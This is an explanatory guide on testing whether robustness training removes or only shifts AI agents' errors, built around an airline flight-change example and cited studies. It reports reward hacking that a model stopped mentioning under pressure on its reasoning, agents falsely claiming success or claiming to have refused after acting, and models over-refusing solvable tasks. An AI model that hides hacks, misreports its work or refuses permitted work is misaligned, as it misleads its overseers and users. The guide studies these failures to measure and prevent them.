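# How to test whether robustness training removes an AI agent's errors or only moves them

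## What it means to remove an agent's errors or only move them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking database, and reading what they return. These tools sometimes time out, refuse access or return wrong data. Developers use robustness training to try to keep an agent working when tools fail, data are wrong or conditions change. They usually judge the result by the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did the task. A higher success rate means the agent failed less often in the tests, but it doesn't show whether the remaining failures have become harder to notice or more harmful, or whether the agent now fails in conditions that nobody tested.

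Google published an example from its own training in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

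If we assume that the 26% rise tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone scanning the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less often. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* shows that Google is not the only company to have put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning).

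### A flight change and a time-out

The same thing can happen in more ordinary work. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent looks up the booking, searches Thursday's flights and calls the tool that makes the change, but gets a time-out instead of a confirmation. A run, or trajectory, is one attempt at the task, with every message, tool call and tool response in order. The model reaches the booking system only through the harness, the software that passes it tool results, sets its limits and collects its answer. A different harness can change the success rate even when the model stays the same, so anyone measuring the effect of training has to keep the harness fixed.

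After a time-out, the change may or may not have gone through. The run is correct if the agent looks up the booking again, finds it still set for Tuesday, repeats the call and confirms the new date. It is a visible failure if the agent keeps trying until it runs out of steps, or tries what it can and reports that the change did not work, because anyone can see that the task is undone. It is a silent failure if the agent tells the customer that the Thursday seat is booked while the database still has Tuesday, and the customer may only find out at the airport. It is a needless stop if the agent hands the case to a human after the first time-out when one more call would have settled it.

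Robustness training shows the model many runs like this one. Developers often produce them by fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data. PALADIN, an earlier method described in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), inserts tool errors into existing runs and trains agents to recover from them. Its trained agents recovered in 89.86% of cases, compared with 23.75% for untrained agents. These figures don't show what happened in the roughly 10% of cases where the trained agents didn't recover.

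Researchers also use fault injection for testing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run a set of tasks normally and again with injected faults such as time-outs, then divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. Because this score depends only on success rates, an agent whose failures are all silent can score the same as one whose failures are all visible. They propose eleven other measures, partly because a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting mistake the same as deleted files.

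### Where the errors can go

The move from visible to silent failure most directly misleads whoever relies on the agent. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives two examples from programming. If an agent runs a command with an option that the installed version does not support, it gets an error message and can try again. But if it replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the contents have shifted by one line, it overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Training could push an agent from the first kind of mistake towards the second if the reward depended only on the final message, because "your flight is changed" would earn the same reward whether or not it was true.

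Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they fail silently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents multi-step tasks with failing tools. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of the faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but DeepSeek asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%. This compares two different models, not one model before and after training, so it isn't evidence about what training does. It does show that readers need the silent failure rate as well as the success rate.

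An agent can also avoid wrong claims by making hardly any claims. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count catalogue records through an interface that sometimes mishandled part of the query and returned a plausible but wrong number. When the researchers told three frontier models to check the counts themselves, wrong answers under these faults fell from 70.2% to 4.5%. But on tasks without faults, correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. An instruction caused this change, but training that punishes wrong answers more than refusals could plausibly have the same effect.

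Stopping with "cannot be determined" was sensible for some of the faults in that experiment, because they returned the same wrong number on every call. To count needless stops, researchers have to know which tasks the agent could have finished.

Dip and colleagues also ran a small training experiment that bears on whether training can shift errors from trained faults to untrained ones. They taught Phi-4-mini, a small language model, to repair a wrong count after a warning from the harness. The training covered one fault, in which the interface drops the last condition of a query. With some randomness in the model's output, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 1.1% on that fault but rose from 72.8% to 90.0% on two faults outside the training. Dip and colleagues conclude that the repair skill does not carry over to new faults, and that the model now confidently gives a wrong number where it would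 once have declined to answer.

When the model always chose its most likely next word, some of the benefit did carry over to five untrained faults, where wrong answers fell from 73.3% to 45.3%. But a test with only the trained fault would have shown almost no wrong answers in either setting. It would not have shown that the model still got nearly half of the other cases wrong in this setting, and nine tenths of them in the other.

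Errors can also shift between tasks. An agent might get better at changing dates and worse at issuing refunds, and its average score would still rise if most of the test tasks were date changes. This matters because an airline that knows its agent is bad at refunds can have its staff handle them. It can do much less about an agent that fails at random on any task, though as Rabanser and colleagues point out, both agents may have the same accuracy.

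Robustness training can also replace many minor errors with a few serious ones while the average improves. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sends every call twice and keeps the second response. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool workflows, this raised task success from 39.9% to 60.4% when the fault hit only the first call. It also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, so the traveller gets the Thursday flight but may pay for it twice. The harness was built to repeat calls, but an agent could learn the same habit from training that rewards retrying and never checks for duplicates. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall average because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

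### An example with numbers

Suppose a team tests an agent in 400 runs before robustness training and 400 runs after it (the numbers are invented). Each run before training is matched with a run after training that has the same task and the same faults, and every task can be solved despite the faults.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 240 (60%) | 280 (70%) |
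| Visible failure | 120 (30%) | 40 (10%) |
| Silent failure | 28 (7%) | 60 (15%) |
| Needless stop | 12 (3%) | 20 (5%) |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

The training removed some errors and moved others. The success rate rose from 60% to 70%, with the trained agent finishing 40 more tasks and the number of runs that went wrong falling from 160 to 120. But silent failures more than doubled. The drop of 80 in visible failures was matched by 40 more correct runs, 32 more silent failures and 8 more needless stops.

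Training made the agent's reports of success less reliable for a customer who has only the agent's word. Assuming the agent reports success in every correct run, it said "done" in 268 runs before training and 340 after. About one in ten of those reports was false before training, and more than one in six after. Whether the airline should prefer the trained agent depends on how much each kind of failure costs it. If a needless stop and a visible failure cost the airline the same amount, the trained agent is the worse choice when a silent failure costs more than 2.25 times that amount.

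The totals do not show which runs changed. A net gain of 40 correct runs could mean that training fixed 40 runs and spoiled none, or that it fixed 160 and spoiled 120. To find out which happened, the team has to compare the matched runs pair by pair.

The results in the table could have other explanations. The second test may have been easier. Even with identical tasks and settings, agents do not always meet the same faults. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, a fault fired only if the agent made a particular call, and in 118 of the 2,100 runs set up to include a fault, it never fired. The trained agent may also have had more compute, in the form of more steps, longer reasoning or extra attempts, and the untrained agent might have done as well with the same allowance. Finally, the test tasks or their answers may have leaked into the training data, so the agent could be remembering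 a solution instead of recovering from a fault.

Chance could also explain a difference in errors before and after training. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where the settings allowed it, and agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs. Two batches of runs would therefore differ somewhat even if the training had no effect.

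Grading can also go wrong. Answer keys can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. A grader who knows which agent had the training may grade its runs more leniently. A grader who relies on the agent's own report will count every silent failure as a success. In the example above, that grader would put the success rate at 67% before training and 85% after it, and would find no silent failures.

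## Stating the claim, the comparison arms and the outcomes to count

The airline's team wants to report that training made its agent more robust, but that claim is too vague to test. Whether it is true could depend on the harness and on the kind of fault, such as time-outs or stale data. A testable version specifies that the trained and untrained agents get the same booking tasks, harness, injected faults and step limit. It also includes a prediction that could turn out false, here that the trained agent will fail less often in total than the untrained one and that no kind of failure (visible failure, silent failure or needless stop) will rise by more than 2 percentage points.

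Each of these details can change the answer. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared ten models with and without a disturbance in their surroundings. Kimi-K3 was the most robust on one set of tasks but mid-ranked on another. The kind of fault also matters. In *OccuBench* (2026), nine models completed 67.5% of tasks without faults, 62.6% when the faults raised explicit errors and 53.4% when the faults raised no explicit error.

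The team also has to name the program that checks the results. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a scoring fault in a study of four agents on τ-bench. The benchmark's scorer ran the reference solution on the database to work out the right answer, then left the changes in place. Chen's harness scored each run afterwards, so it was often grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent that had ranked first dropped to third.

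### Putting every run in one class

The four outcomes in the airline example only add up to 400 if every run falls into exactly one of them. The simplest way to guarantee this is to apply the definitions in a fixed order and stop at the first that fits:

1. The run is correct if the database shows the requested result and the agent's final message agrees with it.
2. It is a silent failure if the agent reports that it did the task.
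3. It is a needless stop if the agent gave up with steps left and without trying a recovery step that the team had listed for that fault.
4. Every other run is a visible failure.

Suppose the flight change went through despite the time-out, but the agent tells the customer that the change failed without looking up the booking. The run isn't correct, because the message is wrong even though the database is right. It is a needless stop, because looking up the booking was on the list of recovery steps. A vague message such as "the change should now be in place" counts as a report of success, because the customer will probably rely on it. If a customer asks for two changes and the agent makes one but reports both, the run is a silent failure.

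Some faults make the task impossible, such as when the change tool stays down for the whole run. The team should then score the agent as correct if it leaves the booking alone and tells the customer why. Claiming success is still a silent failure, and running out of steps or stopping without explanation is a visible one. A needless stop can't occur on these tasks. Their results belong in a separate table, because an agent that gave up on every task and explained why would get a perfect score on the impossible ones.

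*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both acting and stopping with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Across 17 models, the average was 80.6% on the tasks that called for action and 59.1% on those that called for stopping. The two best models scored almost the same on pairs, at 59.5% and 59.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on acting and 65.4% on stopping, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping, and a test with only solvable tasks would have shown only the improvement.

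An agent can also be right to stop and ask a question. One task in *Claw-Eval* (2026) tells the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Nine of 14 models scored zero in all three attempts because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking.

### Recording harm separately

A run can complete the task and still cause damage, as when the traveller gets the Thursday seat but pays for it twice. Labelling this run only "correct" or "failure" would hide either the double payment or the completed change. The team should keep the outcome class and separately record whether each run had harmful side effects, including runs classed as correct.

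The harm flag should also cover attempts. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer they should have held back, and it failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the runs where models should have stopped, they acted (or, on tasks that only asked for information, answered) and then claimed to have refused. Under the definitions above, such a run counts as a visible failure because the agent doesn't claim to have done the task, so only the harm flag will show whether it took an action it should have held back.

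Rabanser and colleagues grade each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average weight. This product can hide the kind of shift that the outcome classes are meant to expose. In 400 runs, for example, 16 low violations and 4 high ones both give 0.01. The team should therefore report the number of violations at each level.

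### The agents to compare

Comparing the agent before and after training shows how much changed but not why. The team needs at least four arms (agents or conditions to compare), each allowed the same number of steps, tokens and attempts.

| Arm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Gives the starting point |
| Agent with the same amount of training, without faults | Excludes the explanation that any extra practice on booking tasks would have helped as much |
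| Fault-trained agent | The agent that the claim is about |
| Untrained agent with a better prompt or harness | Excludes the explanation that a cheaper change outside the model would have done the same |

If training without faults also raised success from 60% to 68%, for example, only 2 points of the fault-trained agent's 10-point gain would come from practising with faults. The last arm could use a harness that looks up the booking after every time-out and passes the result to the agent. If the harness alone brought success to 70%, the airline wouldn't need the training.

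The best evidence that the harness matters this much comes from Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*. They changed one factor at a time on the same tasks, in nearly 0.9 million runs across nine benchmarks, four models, four harnesses, three budgets and four skill conditions. A skill here is a set of written instructions added to the prompt, so they didn't test training the model itself. But training raises the same problem, since a gain measured in one harness may not exist in another.

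Jin and colleagues found three patterns, which they illustrate with the small model Qwen3.5-9B:

- **Absorbed gains.** On SQuAD, a reading test, an 18-word skill that told the model to give the shortest possible answer added 66.2 points in the simplest harness. It added only 2.2 in a harness that set the answer format and asked again when an answer didn't fit. The model had nearly always known the answer, but the grader had rejected its full sentences.
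- **Rescued gains.** On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a skill led the model to repeat badly formed tool calls until it ran out of turns, which cost 22.0 points. Once the harness returned each bad call as an error, the same skill added 1.7 points.
- **Preserved gains.** On a test of following business procedures, the model without a skill made payments whose conditions weren't met, and no error appeared. A skill that added the missing check was worth between 13.3 and 15.2 points in three of the harnesses. It was worth 3.6 in the fourth, which also had the model revise its work.

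Across the 96 combinations of skill, model and benchmark, 18 gains were absorbed, 4 were rescued and 12 were preserved. These counts depend on a five-point cut-off, which Jin and colleagues did not derive from the normal variation between runs. They are still a reason to add a fifth arm, the fault-trained agent in the better harness, because without it the team can't tell whether the training still adds anything once the harness improves.

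The study also bears on which errors an agent is likely to recover from. Jin and colleagues measured how many of Qwen3.5-9B's failures became successes when the harness returned errors and allowed up to three retries. On SQuAD, the model recovered from 76.9% of the failures that had shown an error signal and 1.3% of those that hadn't. On the Wikipedia questions, the rates were 24.2% and 1.5%. The gap was much smaller on spreadsheet tasks, at 21.5% and 17.4%, and there was none on the business procedures. A visible error wasn't always enough for recovery. In a programming benchmark, the model received an error in at least 70% of runs and repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results didn't point to a fix. The design can't separate the effect of showing the error from the effect of the retries, and nearly all the SQuAD recoveries were corrections of answer format.

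Still, if an agent mostly needs a visible signal to recover, training on time-outs will probably remove visible failures first and leave silent ones unchanged. The silent share of the remaining failures then rises even if no new silent failure appears. In the airline example, 28 of the 160 original failures were silent, or 17.5%. Removing 40 visible failures and changing nothing else would have raised that share to 23%. The team should therefore measure each class as a share of all runs, where a rise means more failures of that kind. Silent failures in the example rose from 7% to 15% of all runs, and removing visible failures doesn't explain that increase.

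### Why the robustness ratio misleads

Written as a formula, the robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success with faults}}{\text{success without faults}},\ 1\right)$$

and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent measures, repeats the formula. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs without faults and 60% with them, which gives a ratio of 0.75. After training, success without faults has dropped to 70% and success with faults is still 60%. The ratio is now 0.86, although the agent has gained nothing and has got worse at ordinary work.

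The ratio of success with faults to success without them can also fall when the agent improves in both conditions. If training raised success without faults from 80% to 90% and success with faults from 60% to 66%, the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.73.

Other common formulas have the same flaw. *AgentPerturb* reports the percentage of normal success that a model loses under disturbance, which would shrink from 25% to 14% in the case where nothing was gained. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) subtracts the score without faults from the score with them, task by task. In the same case, that gap would shrink from 20 points to 10.

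These measures are informative when the agents do equally well without faults. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one of *AgentPerturb*'s undisturbed task sets, but Qwen lost almost three times as much as Hunyuan under disturbance. Training usually changes the rates both with and without faults, so the team should report both and compare the two agents directly under faults. It should also check that the trained agent hasn't got worse without faults.

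### Deciding in advance what counts as worse

The team's rule is that total failure must fall and no class of failure may rise by more than a stated margin. The second requirement comes from drug trials, where researchers often need to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. They choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept, and then test whether the data rule out a bigger one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The test uses the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new drug passes only if the worst end of that range is within the margin.

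With a 2-point margin, the airline example looks like this. The intervals treat all 800 runs as independent.

| Outcome | Change (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All failures | −10 | −16.6 to −3.4 | Fell |
| Visible failure | −20 | −25.4 to −14.6 | Within the margin |
| Silent failure | +8 | +3.7 to +12.3 | Rose by more than the margin |
| Needless stop | +2 | −0.7 to +4.7 | Undecided |

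The claim fails because silent failures rose by more than the 2-point margin, even at the low end of the interval. The measured rise in needless stops was exactly 2 points, but the true rise could be more than 4, so the team can't say that it stayed within the margin.

A finding of "no significant increase" does not show that there was no increase, though teams often treat it that way. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), one model showed no significant loss, but the interval included a loss of 5 points, so the study does not count that model as non-inferior. An undecided result isn't evidence of harm either. *Stateful CARS* (2026) set a margin of 10 points and had only 15 tasks, and four of its six comparisons failed only because the intervals were wider than the margin.

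The airline's 400 runs per agent have this problem too. If silent failures had stayed at exactly 7%, the interval would still have reached 3.5 points, and the agent would have failed the test. To have an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, the team would need about 2,550 runs per agent.

The margin should depend on how much harm an error does, so a noisy benchmark is not a good reason to widen it. *Operon-S1* (2026) sets its margin from how much the baseline's results vary from run to run, and gives no verdict where the baseline ran only once. That margin reflects what the study can detect, but it allows a larger loss on a noisier benchmark. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points as a default and recommends less where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. The airline could reasonably allow visible failures to rise by 5 points and silent ones by only 1.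 A 1-point margin for both might reject an agent that has learned to report its failures.

A margin also allows an agent to pass when it is measurably worse than its predecessor. Five rounds of training that each add 1.5 points of silent failure would add 7.5 points in total. Comparing each new version with the original agent as well as the last one catches losses that build up this way.

Another weakness of non-inferiority tests is that a bad one is easy to pass. The FDA points out that two drugs can look similar because both work or because neither does. Two agents can likewise have the same measured silent failure rate because the checker misses silent failures or because the faults rarely occurred. The team should confirm that its checker catches deliberately planted silent failures before it draws conclusions from a rate that didn't rise.

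### Requiring every test to pass

The rule involves four tests, and running several tests usually raises the chance of a false success. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), if an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each test and needs to pass only one, its chance of success is about 5% with two independent tests and 22% with ten. Researchers correct for this by making each test stricter.

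The airline's rule needs no such correction, because the agent has to pass all four tests. An agent that is truly worse in even one respect has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all four can't be higher than that. An earlier FDA draft listed this case, called "co-primary" endpoints, among those that don't inflate the error rate.

Requiring an agent to pass every test reduces power, the chance that a good agent passes. A good agent with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four only 41% of the time. It would need about a 95% chance on each to have an 80% chance overall. These figures are only a guide, because the airline's tests count the same runs and so aren't independent, but the team should still plan for more runs than any single test would require.

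### Preregistration

The test is unreliable if the team can choose the rule after seeing the results. It could decide that a 10-point margin was reasonable, reclassify some silent failures as visible, or drop the fault that caused most of them. Preregistration means recording the choices in a timestamped document before the test. For this study, it should contain the claim, the outcome definitions and the order in which they apply, the recovery steps for each fault, the arms, the tasks and faults, the number of runs, the margins, and the permitted reasons for excluding a run. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in training an agent with faults. The preregistration included a 3-point margin for fault types left out of the training.

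Plans still change, and researchers usually deal with this by publishing the changes. Chen kept a numbered list of every departure from the plan. One entry is about an agent from another company, which Chen dropped because it showed none of the breakdowns under study in 120 trial runs. Another is about a planned check of 200 broken-down runs, which covered only 106 because the archive held no more. Preregistration did not protect Chen from the scoring fault, because the plan also relied on the faulty scores.

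## Giving both agents the same tasks and faults, some never trained on

The airline's preregistration lists the tasks and faults, but the comparison is only fair if every arm is tested on the same ones. This is fairly easy for tasks, because the team can write each customer request once, save a copy of the booking database with it, and restore that copy before every run. Otherwise the second agent might start with a booking that the first had already moved to Thursday. The simulated date, the available flights and the instructions to any simulated customer should also stay the same.

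Faults are harder to match, because two agents rarely make the same calls. Suppose the airline's 400 runs per agent come from 100 tasks, each tested under four fault schedules. A schedule is a fixed list of which calls fail during a run and how. The obvious way to write one is by call position, such as "the third call times out".

### Attaching faults to events

Under that schedule, the untrained agent looks up the booking, searches Thursday's flights and then calls the change tool, which times out. It has to find out whether the change went through. The trained agent checks the fare rules before it searches, so its third call is the search. When that times out, it can search again. The trained agent may do better only because its fault was easier to recover from.

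Random faults have the same problem. The test harness described in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) draws a new random number at each tool call to decide whether the call fails. Giving both agents the same random seed (the number that determines the whole random sequence) doesn't fix this, because if one agent makes an extra call, its later calls no longer get the same numbers as the other agent's matching calls.

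*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how this goes wrong in simulated epidemics. In its example, the first random number decides whether person 1 catches a disease, the second sets the incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program has no incubation time to draw, so person 2 gets the second number instead of the third. Vaccinating person 1 can then change whether person 2 falls ill, although nothing in the model connects them.

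Their remedy is to attach each random number to the event that uses it:

$$U_e = g(s, e)$$

Here $s$ is the seed, $e$ is a label for the event, and $g$ is a fixed function that turns the two into a number between 0 and 1. The same seed and label always give the same number, no matter how many other numbers the program has drawn.

Sakib applies this to agents by labeling each call with the tool, the resource and the repeat number. In the airline example, a label could be "change tool, booking 4471, attempt 1". If a quarter of calls should fail, a call fails when the schedule gives it a number below 0.25. If the schedule gives 0.11 for the first attempt and 0.58 for the second, either agent's first attempt to change that booking fails and its second goes through, no matter how many searches came before. The label leaves out free text, such as search queries, so an agent can't get a new draw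 by rewording a request.

Choosing the label means deciding which events count as the same, and Buffalo and colleagues stress that this can't be automated. If the airline's label included the flight number, agents that chose the morning and evening flights would get different draws for the same change. Leaving the flight number out makes sense if time-outs have nothing to do with the flight. A label can also be too broad. Without the repeat number, every retry would get the same draw as the first attempt, so a passing time-out would become a permanent outage. Sakib needed three versions to get this right. The first attached faults to the position of the call, which Sakib lists as a defect, and the second attached them to the request.

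Even with good labels, the two agents won't encounter exactly the same faults. An agent that makes more calls will encounter more faults, and one that doesn't wait out a rate limit will keep hitting it. These differences come from the agents' behaviour, so the team should leave them in and report the number of faults per run for each arm.

### Changing a single response

The team can also change one tool response and hold the rest fixed. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) does this by recording a run with working tools and storing every response. It then runs the agent again and replays the stored response to each matching call, except for one response that it alters. Once the agent departs from the recorded run, its new calls go to the live tools.

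Their library has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and the five agents they tested passed between 77 and 105 of them. A developer can apply a fix and run the identical fault again. With automatic retries, the weakest agent, which used a Llama model, passed all 10 time-out scenarios, up from 3. It passed only about 3 or 4 of the 10 stale-data scenarios, whatever the fix.

This method is good for finding out whether a particular fault caused a particular failure. The airline could use it on pairs of runs where the trained agent failed and the untrained one succeeded. It is less useful for estimating how often an agent will fail in service, because each run has only one fault and every fault type has the same number of scenarios.

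### How much matching helps

Matching makes a comparison more precise because some tasks and schedules are hard for both agents. Score each run 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $A$ and $B$ be the scores of the trained and untrained agents in a matched pair. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same pairs. The stronger this tendency is, the less the difference between the agents depends on which tasks and faults the team happened to pick.

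In the airline example, $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and $\mathrm{Var}(B)$ is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives 0.45 if the runs are unrelated. Now suppose both agents are correct in 210 of the 400 pairs. The covariance is 210/400 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105, and the variance of the difference drops to 0.24. The 95% interval for the 10-point gain narrows from between 3.4 and 16.6 points to between 5.2 and 14.8. Without matching, the team would need 750 runs per agent to be as precise. (These figures treat the 400 pairs as independent. The four schedules of one task aren't quite independent, so a careful analysis keeps them together.)

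Matching doesn't always narrow the interval. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that the benefit depends on the covariance. If training fixed 160 runs and broke 120, both agents would be correct in only 120 pairs, and the covariance would be −0.12. The interval would then run from 1.9 to 18.1 points. It is still the right interval to report, because the net effect is less certain when training changes so many outcomes in both directions.

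Matching the tasks and faults also doesn't remove the randomness in the agents' own behavior. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models each solve about half the questions, and the comparison ignores which ones each model solved, their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each question as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two agent runs of the same task without any faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

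Sakib measured how much of the variation comes from the faults. For each of 16 tasks, an agent made eight attempts under each of eight schedules. The "luck share" is the part of the variance in success that the schedule explains:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is the variance between schedules and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is the variance from everything else, including the agent's own randomness. The difference between two attempts by the same agent has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ if they use separate schedules and $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ if they share one. The luck share was between 33% and 38% before training and between 44% and 53% after it. At 35%, a comparison with separate schedules needs about 1.5 times as many attempts to be as precise as one with shared schedules. In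 Sakib's first version of the simulation, the luck share was only 3%, so sharing schedules would have barely improved precision.

Matched pairs also reveal changes that cancel out in an average. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice on how to recover helps agents more than a neutral reminder, matching runs by task, agent framework, fault and repetition. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average effect was exactly zero because advice fixed eight runs and spoiled eight others. Four of the fixed runs involved a forged confirmation that a check had been done, and three of the spoiled runs had no fault. With so few changes, this could be chance, but fixes in some runs and new failures in others are the pattern to look for when errors may have moved. The nine test tasks were new, but all came from one workflow in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and Gupta does not present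 them as new domains.

### What to keep out of training

If the test uses the same kinds of faults as the training, a high score may mean only that the agent has learned to handle those faults. The team should therefore keep some conditions out of training and use them only for testing. The conclusions it can draw will depend on which conditions it chooses.

| Kept out of training | Airline example | What a good result supports |
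|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New customers and bookings | The agent hasn't just memorised the training bookings |
| Domain | Hotel reservations | The skill works outside flights |
| Tools | A change tool with a new name and new inputs | The agent can follow an unfamiliar tool's description |
| Fault type | A flight search that leaves out the departure times | The agent can handle a problem it never practised |
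| Persistence | An outage that lasts the whole run, after training on short ones | The agent adapts when retrying doesn't work |
| Position in the run | A fault at step 15, after training on faults in the first five steps | The agent can recover late in a task |

The easiest mistake is to present a new instance of a trained fault as a new kind of fault. Dip and colleagues trained a Phi-4-mini model to repair counts under one fault. With no randomness in its output, the model also gave no wrong answers on reworded tasks with that fault, so a study that held out only the wording would have reported complete success. The model still got nearly half of the cases with other faults wrong.

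What the model learns to do also affects how well the training carries over. A version of Phi-4-mini trained to refuse instead of repair was wrong in only 6.7% of cases with untrained faults. It gave fewer wrong answers, but this doesn't show that it can finish more tasks. Both versions were wrong every time the interface returned false answers that were consistent with one another.

One way to tell a new kind of fault from a new instance of a trained one is to ask whether the response the agent practised would still work. If looking up the record and trying again solves both a time-out on a date change and a time-out on a refund, the refund fault is a new instance of the date-change fault. But suppose that no timed-out change in training had ever gone through, so the agent could always repeat the call safely. A time-out after a payment has gone through is then a new kind of fault, because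 repeating the call charges the customer twice. The team should classify its faults this way in the preregistration, before it knows which ones the agent handles well.

Training in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) included disturbances that could be written into the training data in advance, but left out the whole category of faults that appear only when a tool responds during a run. Most of the gap caused by those faults remained after training, but 27% of it closed, which the paper presents as evidence that the skill carried over.

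Lv, Wu and colleagues (*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, 2026) tested agents on tool changes that never appeared in training. They gave tools new names, replaced the names with random strings, or kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. They also changed what a tool did, such as multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.5. A random name tests whether the agent reads the description, while a changed calculation tests whether it follows the new description or the rule it remembers. Agents trained on example runs and agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) both did worse when conditions changed, to varying degrees.

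A new domain can change the kinds of errors agents make as well as their number. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) classified the failures of trained agents inside and outside their training environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, losing track of the situation or of their own earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of errors among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. A team that tested only in the training environment could have dismissed these errors as minor.

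How long a fault lasts matters because a habit that works on short faults may be useless on long ones. When Dip and colleagues had the harness send every call twice, success on ToolMaze rose from 32.5% to 56.0% for faults that lasted two calls, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% for faults that never cleared. An agent trained only on short faults could learn to repeat its calls in the same way and look robust until it met a long outage.

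The best way to recover may also depend on when the fault happens. *AndroidFlux* (2026) studied 312 runs in which agents operating a phone made a mistake. Returning the agent to the moment before the mistake raised success by 8.76 points when the mistake came early and 3.41 when it came late. Giving the agent one correct recovery action hardly helped after early mistakes but added 5.86 points after late ones. Training on early faults may therefore teach a response that works less well later.

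### A worked design

Sakib's *Luck Is Not Skill* combines event-keyed faults, held-out fault types and decision rules fixed in advance. It studies a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent attempts each task eight times and learns from the attempts that score above the average of the eight. If each attempt meets different faults, one may score higher only because its faults were easier. Sakib therefore compared agents whose eight attempts shared one fault schedule with agents whose attempts each had a different schedule. Both sets of agents trained with faults, so the main comparison tests how to use faults in training, not whether to use them.

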